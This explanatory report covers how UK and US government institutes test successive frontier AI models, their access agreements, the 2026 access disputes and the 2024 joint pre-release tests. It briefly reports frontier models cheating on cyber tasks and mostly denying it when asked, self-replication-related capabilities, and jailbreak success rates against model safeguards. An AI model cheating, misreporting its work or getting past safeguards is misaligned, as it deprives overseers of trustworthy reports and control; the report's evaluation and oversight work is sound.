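# Government testing of successive frontier AI models as a long-term baseline

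## What repeated government testing is meant to provide

Since November 2023 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, has tested the most capable AI models of each new generation, often before their developers release them. A body within the US standards agency does similar work. Both look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computers or advising on biological weapons. They have now tested several generations of models, so they have a record of results over time.

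The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives one example of results tracked over time. In early 2024, the best models completed the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks just over 10% of the time. By late 2025, they completed them 50% of the time. "Apprentice" is the second of four difficulty levels and corresponds to a person with one to three years of professional experience in computer security. Many tasks of this kind are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a short piece of text hidden in a target computer system.

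To get a score, the institute has a model attempt each task ten times. A task that the model solves in three attempts out of ten counts as 0.3, and the model's score is the average over all the tasks. The institute then draws a line that steps up whenever a new model beats every earlier one. If $S(m)$ is the score of model $m$, the height of the line at date $t$ is

$$B(t)=\max\{S(m) : m \text{ released by } t\}$$

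so the line can never fall. A weak release leaves no mark on it. That suits the question of what the strongest model can do, but it is no help to anyone who wants to compare companies, and the institute leaves the models unnamed anyway.

A series like this is a longitudinal baseline, a set of results from the same measure on successive model generations, with which people can compare the next result. A score of 50% on its own means that a model solves half of a set of tasks. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 9% as the best models' score in late 2023. Compared with that figure, a score of 50% means that the ability went from rare to ordinary in about two years.

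### Two bodies, five names

When the chair of Britain's AI Security Institute arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, the chair recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Ministers thought that early or overly broad regulation could damage innovation. They wanted people inside government who could measure the risks of AI, so that policymakers would understand them. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, eleven countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

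The new AI Safety Institute ran its first published baseline exercise in April 2024, on models that were already public. It tested their cyber skills, chemistry and biology, protections against misuse, and ability to act without supervision. On 14 February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. By its own count, its technical staff has grown from about 30 in May 2024 to more than 100.

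The American body grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a budget of $10 million and no direct power to regulate, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a secondary reference page. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained within NIST. NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the change by complaining about censorship and regulation, as quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

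NIST's page on the center now uses its newest name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI). British officials also used the name on 12 October 2026, in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The change follows a wider one across the federal government, which now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The center still tests ordinary commercial models, and some of its assessments still carry the CAISI name, so anyone following its work has to search under more than one name.

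### What the testers test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a frontier model of 2023 would no longer count as one. The UK's AI Security Institute chooses which systems to test by looking for those likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the amount of computation that went into training as a rough guide, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

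One model name can refer to several versions, because developers save versions, called checkpoints, as they work on a model. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and later received a newer one. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Differences between checkpoints can also distort a trend line. For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later checkpoint but plotted the score at the model's original release date. If later checkpoints are stronger, those early points are too high, and progress since then looks slower than it was.

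Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training the model to refuse or running a second program that monitors the conversation. Testers measure the strength of safeguards by attacking them. In one comparison of two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and over 7 hours to get past the second's.

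A model's score also depends on its scaffold and token budget, and changing either can change the score even when the model stays the same. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. A token budget limits how many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, a model may use on a task. After two weeks of work on a better scaffold, the AI Security Institute raised one model's results on its cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The better scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens to match the plainer one's success rate.

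All the scores so far come from capability tests, which measure what a model can do when asked. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the aim as finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. The tester tries to draw out the model's best performance, so a failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. Behavior tests measure what a model does without being asked to. The tester sets up a situation, lets the model act and counts how often it lies, cheats or breaks a rule.

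Models have become better at simplified versions of the steps they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power. The best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The AI Security Institute points out that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would try this on its own. The institute does have evidence that models cheat unasked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

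### Why compare with the first model and not the last

People usually judge a new model against the one before it. Suppose eight releases in a row each add five points to the best score on some test, raising it from 10% to 50%. (The endpoints are those of the apprentice series, but the other numbers are invented.) Each comparison would show only a small improvement, even though the total gain is 40 points.

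Statistics make the steps even easier to wave away. The UK institute calculates the uncertainty of a score as the standard error of the mean, $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task scores and $n$ is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, that comes to 0.4/5 = 0.08, or eight points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about eleven points. A five-point step is well inside that, and the institute sensibly warns against reading much into small differences. The whole forty-point climb is more than three and a half times the error. So a careful reader could dismiss every single step, with good reason each time, and miss the climb. (A comparison task by task would do somewhat better, since both models face the same tasks.)

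The worry behind this is what sociologists call normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standards because earlier departures caused no disaster. Each accepted departure becomes the standard by which the group judges the next. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

This report examines the idea that a fixed measure protects against gradual acceptance by letting people compare the newest model with the first. The official case for testing does not go this far. The AI Security Institute calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities and safeguards, so that governments can adjust their response. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists transparency, public understanding and evidence for policy. Those aims need a good record. Resisting gradual acceptance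 also needs people who look back through the record and are prepared to be bothered by it.

The concept also fits some results better than others. A rising score on cyber tasks is not a departure from a standard unless someone has set one, and the same skill helps people who defend networks. Cheating fits better because developers do not want their models to cheat, and if every generation does it a little, people may come to see it as normal.

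### What has to stay fixed

A series of tests can serve as a fixed reference point only if the evaluator, the evaluator's access, the measure, and the limit on what is acceptable all stay the same.

Access covers which checkpoint the developer provides, whether its safeguards are on, how long the testers have and what they may do with it. The AI Security Institute has asked for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the means to train the model further. It has since acknowledged that it often lacks the means for further training. If testers receive one generation without refusals and the next with them, the newer model may score lower only because it declined to answer, and the scores would suggest a fall in ability that never happened. The US center works through voluntary agreements with developers, so the terms are open to negotiation each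 time.

The measure includes the scoring, the scaffold and the token budget as well as the tasks. For one of its cyber series, the UK AI Security Institute holds the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it accepts that this understates what the newest models can do. I would not call this a flaw in the method, since any evaluator has to choose between keeping a test the same and updating it to match how people use models. Labels can also be inconsistent. The institute gives an apprentice one to three years of experience in the glossary of its trends report, but less than one year in the summary.

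Another organization could probably continue the series if it had the same tasks and instructions. But the UK institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so in practice continuity depends on one body keeping its people, its methods and its freedom to report. The British record here is fairly steady. In the United States, control of the center has shifted more than once. A letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) published in June 2026 cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to two officials already invited to co-manage the center. The center's remit has also widened, and NIST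 now expects it to assess foreign systems and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. A reader who compares a 2024 result with one from 2026 is therefore relying on an organization with a different job and different managers, though none of this means that anyone has altered a score.

The limit is the test result at which people have agreed in advance that action is required. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described its goal of tying each dangerous capability to a set of tests and deciding beforehand which results would cross the line. Without such a limit, a rise from 10% to 50% shows that a capability has increased, but people start debating whether the result is too high only after they have seen it and carried on as before. A limit also needs somebody with the authority to act on it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute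 wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, which leaves action to ministers, legislators and the companies themselves.

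## Securing access to models before release

Neither government can test a model before release unless the company gives it access, and the terms of that access affect the score. An evaluator with poor access can still learn a good deal about one model, but a long-term baseline requires roughly the same terms for every generation.

A little algebra shows why. Let $A$ be the best score a model could reach on a test, and let $d$ be the amount by which the tester falls short of it because of limited time or limited access. The tester records $S=A-d$. Between two generations the recorded change is

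$$S_2-S_1=(A_2-A_1)-(d_2-d_1)$$

If the shortfall is the same both times, it cancels out, and the trend is right even though both scores are too low. If the second company allows less testing time than the first, the second shortfall, $d_2$, is larger, and the measured trend understates the real progress. Consistently mediocre access can therefore be better for tracking a trend than excellent access one year and poor access the next. For deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, $d$ should be as close to zero as possible, regardless of what happened in the last test. Evaluators usually have to track the trend and judge the current model at the same time.

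### What the evaluator has to obtain

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the evaluator has to know which checkpoint it has and how that checkpoint differs from the version customers will get. In November 2025 AISI published tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, for three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 further before release, the released version could score somewhat higher or lower than the snapshot.

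Access to older models also matters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue for "stable" access, meaning that outsiders can keep using the same model after newer ones replace it. Other people can then repeat an evaluation, and developers cannot pick out their best runs. Evaluators who run a long-term series have another reason to want stable access: when they change a test, they have to run an old model on the new version to find out whether the test got harder.

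On time, Charnock and colleagues describe a range that starts at no access before release and runs through less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing organization, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with five days could not have done the institute's two weeks of scaffold work before release, and its score for the same model would have come out lower. (The loss shrinks if the scaffold already exists from an earlier model, which is one advantage of having the same evaluator come back each time.)

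Capability tests need a version of the model that does not refuse, while safeguard tests need the safeguards switched on. An evaluator with only the public product may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and request limits may leave too few runs for sound statistics. The UK's AISI gets more access than this. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes cyber tests with open internet access and "some safety filters disabled". Which filters are disabled matters for a baseline, because disabling a different set in the next generation would change $d$.

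With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access, the deepest kind, lets the evaluator inspect everything and train the model further (fine-tuning). An evaluator with white-box access can train away leftover refusals, or train the model on the format of a task, so that a low score is more likely to reflect a lack of ability.

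Grey-box access brings a smaller gain in precision because it lets the evaluator see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question right half the time. If the evaluator asks it ten times and counts the right answers, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/10}\approx0.16$, so a result between about 0.3 and 0.7 would be unsurprising. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can get the probability of one-half directly. This works for short answers but helps much less with a cyber task that has hundreds of steps.

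Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. An outsider with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and one who can fine-tune the model and study its safety filters could learn how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and nondisclosure agreements, as companies in other industries do with auditors. They also suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change, with perhaps basic access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a step change.

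That is a reasonable way to use scarce staff time, but it would be awkward for a baseline. Models that developers expected to be big advances would get tests that draw out more of their ability than the tests given to minor updates. The series would then exaggerate the jumps and understate the small gains, which people tend to stop noticing.

Who can use the baseline depends on the right to publish the results. Officials can compare unpublished results, which may be enough for some purposes. But a nondisclosure agreement that protects trade secrets can also keep an embarrassing score from the public. If the developer can decide case by case, the public series will include only results it did not object to publishing.

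### The agreements, from 2024 to May 2026

The UK institute began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, soon after the Bletchley Park summit. On 1 April 2024 it signed a partnership with its American counterpart. According to AISI, the two bodies would test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and let experts move between them. Shared access helps a baseline because two evaluators with the same model can check each other's scores. But each government still needed the companies' consent to access their models.

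In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its UK counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

Little is public about the terms of access in Britain. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025 as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". On 11 December 2025 it announced a new memorandum with Google DeepMind and presented it as an expansion of their joint research. On 5 May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand AI-related harm. These announcements describe the subject of the work, but not how many days of access the institute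 gets, or whether Microsoft has promised it every major model or only those Microsoft chooses.

The US center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on the same day in May. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the British notices. The agreements allow the center to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

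The announcement includes no minimum number of days, no rule on checkpoints and no promise to publish results. It also does not specify when developers leave the safeguards in place, which an outsider would need to know to compare two generations of models.

*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, an Axios article, cites a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were also continuing under updated memoranda. The new text reflects instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The access terms for the two companies with the longest record of American testing therefore changed partway through the series, and the public announcement does not list the changes. Around the same time, Chris Fall became the center's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost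 the job within four days.

### The executive order and the review of closed models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and decide how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

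A May draft of the order allowed a window of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order set the maximum at 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is at the long end of the range that Charnock and colleagues describe. A company could offer three days and still comply. The government's access is also subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) quotes.

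The officials who run a classified test with a classified threshold could still use it as a good baseline if they kept both the same, but outsiders could not check whether the threshold had changed. The order's test also concerns cyber ability, so it would give no trend for biology or misbehavior.

Within weeks the administration went well beyond a voluntary framework. After the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government restricted their export and Anthropic withdrew access. Britain asked for an exemption, and *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington's answer was "zero chance". The administration later lifted the restrictions.

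Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Officials had already previewed the model's abilities, and one source attributed the request to its "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI cooperated, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

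The order had given the government 60 days to finish the framework, but the deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement. Three days later, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle a review process that would cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) explains the exemption for open models, which anyone can download, as a likely attempt to keep the United States competitive with China. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* gives the same account of the meeting, citing four unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

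How much the exemption weakens a baseline depends on the question the baseline is meant to answer. In July 2026 AISI found that the best recent open models performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Leaving open models out would therefore barely change a trend line for the world's strongest model, but it would matter a great deal to anyone asking what a criminal can run at home with the safeguards removed. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and AISI could see it narrowing only because it tested both kinds.

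### September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar American organizations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out before a release. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organizations and working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. In the same week, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model.

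On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, identifies their sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

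The official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked why, the official said "because they're American companies" and called the arrangement "our policy with every new frontier model". The claim about policy is hard to judge. The UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier, which would fit the policy only if American officials had finished with Astra first.

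A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute continued to study the models it could access, and on 28 September it published a study of how GPT-6 Astra behaves in simulations.

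On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico described a request, which would have left the companies a choice.

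The change seems to have been real, because in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. But in the forty days between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the report of the reversal, four named models came out without a British test beforehand, as far as the press reports show.

### Which models each body tested

The following list is based on public announcements and news reports. "Timing unclear" means the source reports a test but does not make clear whether it took place before release. A dash means none of the works named above reports a test. Developers' technical documents describe some outside tests that governments do not announce, so a dash is weak evidence that no test took place.

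| Model and developer | Date | UK institute | US government | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | Results November 2024 | Before release, jointly | Before release, jointly | AISI |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Results December 2024 | Before release, jointly | Before release, jointly | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | Results November 2025 | Tested, timing unclear | — | AISI |
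| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Results November 2025 | Before release, in under a week | — | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Results November 2025 | Before release, on a snapshot | — | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Results April 2026 | Tested, timing unclear | — | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Results spring 2026 | Tested, timing unclear | — | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Launched June 2026 | Tested by July, timing unclear | — | AISI |
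| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Planned release, June 2026 | — | Officials previewed it before release | Axios |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Results July 2026 | Jointly, timing unclear | Jointly, timing unclear | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | Did not receive it | US organizations had access | Jones |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Tested in the week of release | — | Jones |
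| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly held back | White House wanted US review first | Kelly |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Before release | — | UK institute, December 2026 |

Almost every row in the table is for a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind has agreements with both governments, yet AISI names no Google model in the titles and summaries of its posts. AISI's list of posts also has no test of a single named model between December 2024 and November 2025, although its trend lines cover that period. The trend lines do not name the models, so an outsider who sees a flat stretch cannot tell whether progress slowed or a strong model was missing.

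The public record of US testing has even more gaps. The US center had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but few of them can be publicly matched to a named release, partly because of limits on what the center may publish.

### How a missing model bends the line

The institute's trend line takes the best score so far. If the evaluator has tested only some of the models, the line it can draw is the maximum over a smaller set, so at every date

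$$B_{\text{seen}}(t)\le B(t)$$

Leaving a model out can lower the line showing the best score to date or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Suppose three models released in January, April and July would score 40%, 55% and 70% (invented figures). If the evaluator misses the April model, the line stays at 40% for six months and then rises thirty points. Someone who looked at it in June would conclude that progress had stopped. By July the total rise is correct, but the record shows it as a single step in July instead of two equal steps in April and July.

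A gap in the middle of the trend line for the best model matters little once a stronger model is tested. A gap at the end matters more, because officials usually have to make decisions about the newest model. A competitor's model can fill that gap. If GPT-6 Astra did as well on cyber tasks as Claude Mythos 5.1, the gap in early September did not affect the institute's line for the best model. But Astra's results can't answer questions about one company, such as whether Anthropic's models cheat less than they used to.

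The reason a model is missing also matters. Random gaps would make the series patchier, but over the long run they should not make ability appear to grow faster or slower than it did. The gaps in 2026 were not random. The administration held up GPT-5.6 because it resembled Mythos, and Mythos 5.1 went only to selected American organizations. If the strongest models are the most likely to go missing, the public record will tend to understate the frontier just when it is moving fastest. A misbehavior series could err in either direction, because it does not count only the highest value and nobody can be sure whether the missing models behaved better or worse than the others.

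An evaluator can fill a gap in the baseline by testing the missed model later under the same conditions and plotting its score at the original release date. This works only if the company still offers that version, preferably without its safeguards. The result also comes too late to inform decisions made in the meantime.

### Voluntary access or a legal right

One argument for keeping access voluntary is that companies have already provided it without a law. By May 2026 five large American developers had agreements with the US center, and some were handing over model versions with the safeguards removed. A statute would have to specify what companies must provide, and their lawyers might then treat the legal minimum as the most they should give. Voluntary terms are also quicker to change, and NIST says the center wrote its agreements to allow a rapid response to new developments.

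Competition is another obstacle. TechCentral.ie quotes President Trump telling reporters that the United States should not restrict its companies so much that "we come in second to China". Britain faces a further difficulty because the developers it most wants to test are American. In September, the obstacle was the US government. If a British law had required Anthropic to hand over its models, the company would have had to choose between the two governments, and it might well have chosen its own.

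Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained in August that the country "still lacks a statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models. He added that a voluntary framework limited to closed models concentrates the uncertainty on a handful of companies. This is partly an argument on the companies' behalf. OpenAI had a voluntary agreement but still learned in June that the government wanted a say over its launch date. A company in that position might prefer a law that sets a fixed number of days for evaluation.

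For a baseline, the best reason for a legal right of access is that it could keep the terms steady. In 2026 the US center renegotiated its older agreements, and an informal request from the White House interrupted British access until a minister's lobbying restored it. The April 2024 partnership had promised shared access to models, but it prevented none of this. A law could set the same access period, kind of model version and publishing rule for every developer above some threshold, but it would need to be precise. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, a term vague enough that Charnock and colleagues wrote a paper proposing what it might mean.

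Members of Congress have introduced bills that would make testing mandatory, but none had become law by early December 2026. Even a good American statute would secure access only for an American body. The British body has the longest public series of tests, and its access would still depend on what the US government lets American companies share.

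## Testing one model before release, alone and jointly

Once a company grants access, the evaluator has a few days or weeks to produce a score that people can still interpret years later. The two tests that Britain and the United States ran jointly in late 2024 show how evaluators do this, because both governments published their methods as well as their results. These tests also produced the first pre-release scores in the public series.

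### The steps of a pre-release test

The evaluator first has to record which version of the model it has. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as its June model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), then the two governments' AI safety institutes, labeled the models "new" and "old" in their report on the upgrade and listed the dated identifier customers use to request each one.

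Testers also run the same test on earlier models, called reference models, for comparison. For the upgraded Sonnet, the institutes used the June version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been public for months, so if it could already do a dangerous task, a new model that can also do it adds less risk than its raw score suggests.

The institutes tuned their scaffold mainly for the two Sonnets, which made them less likely to miss a real jump in ability. That bias is sensible when deciding whether to worry about a release. In a long series of tests, though, it makes progress look faster than it is, because the older models run on software built for a newer one.

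The scaffold was a simple loop. At each step it sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the model had done so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed command. The scaffold ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for cyber tasks, a program for taking compiled software apart.

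The loop also needs a limit. In its 2024 cyber tests, the US institute stopped each attempt after 100 messages. Sonnet's score would have dropped by less than one point if the institute had counted only successes within the first 50 messages, so a longer run would probably have added little. Longer runs make more difference now. The UK institute gives models up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving when it reached that limit. The institute keeps to a much smaller token budget when it compares generations of models.

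Before the full run, staff try the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks and check the results for faults, but this does not catch them all. In the Sonnet test, the UK institute discovered only after the full run that changes to its own infrastructure were making the Python tool time out. In other cases, the model found the hidden text but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, and staff later marked those attempts as correct.

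Models choose their words partly at random, so the evaluators ran each cyber task ten times. They could then score the results in two ways. Pass@1 is the average success rate over all attempts, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten tries. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ tries is

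$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=0.1$ and $N=10$ this is about 65%, so the same model could score 10% on average over attempts and 65% on Pass@10. Pass@10 makes sense for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again. But the UK institute's later trend report uses the average over attempts, so the joint tests' Pass@10 scores from 2024 aren't comparable with the 50% that the trend report gives for apprentice tasks in late 2025.

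Finally, both institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each release, and published their reports four weeks after Sonnet came out and 13 days after o1. The exchange has since become closer. Anthropic says testers from both governments examined several versions of the software that screens for attempts to get past its safeguards before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. That helps the company fix problems, but anyone keeping a long-term record then has to decide which version's result belongs to the released model.

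### The first two readings

The institutes published their results for the upgraded Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both tests covered biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 without the full set of protections planned for the public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tasks.

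The table gives the main scores, with Pass@10 in the cyber rows and averages over attempts in the others. The best reference is the highest-scoring comparison model in each test, which by December was often the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best reference | o1 (December) | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
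| Cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (MLAgentBench) | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |
| Machine learning | UK | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Only the US institute published biology results. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, for which the benchmark's creators had collected answers from human experts. With a Python interpreter, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It matched them on reading tables and did worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. o1 matched them on tables and did worse on the rest. The US institute also turned some of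 the sequence questions into open-ended ones, and most models' scores fell. Many of the o1 answers that the automatic scorer marked wrong were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, which a chemist might have accepted.

Both institutes got the upgraded Sonnet to help with most of the harmful requests they tried. The UK institute reused a jailbreak, a way of getting past safeguards, that it had built for the June version. On one public set of harmful questions, the new model complied 78% of the time on the first try, compared with 99% for the June version. Within five tries, the new model complied with 98% of the questions. The institute pointed out that an attack tuned to one model naturally works less well on another, so the lower first-try rate may not mean the safeguards improved.

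In both reports, the institutes warn readers not to take the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. Access was short, the tasks covered a narrow range, and most of the UK cyber tasks were at the two easiest levels. The early o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their scaffolds to help it recover from errors. They noted that a version with better tool use might score higher on many tests, but made no claims about how other versions would do.

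In late 2024 the best models solved fewer than half the apprentice tasks, even with ten tries at each. But by February 2026 every leading model could solve all of the UK institute's basic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

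### The same model, scored twice

The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the November test and a reference model in December. This is a rare chance to see how much a score can change when the model stays the same.

On Cybench, Sonnet went from 32.5% to 35%, which is only one more challenge out of 40. On the UK apprentice tasks it went from 36% to 46%, but this was also only one more task solved, from five of 14 in November to six of 13 in December.

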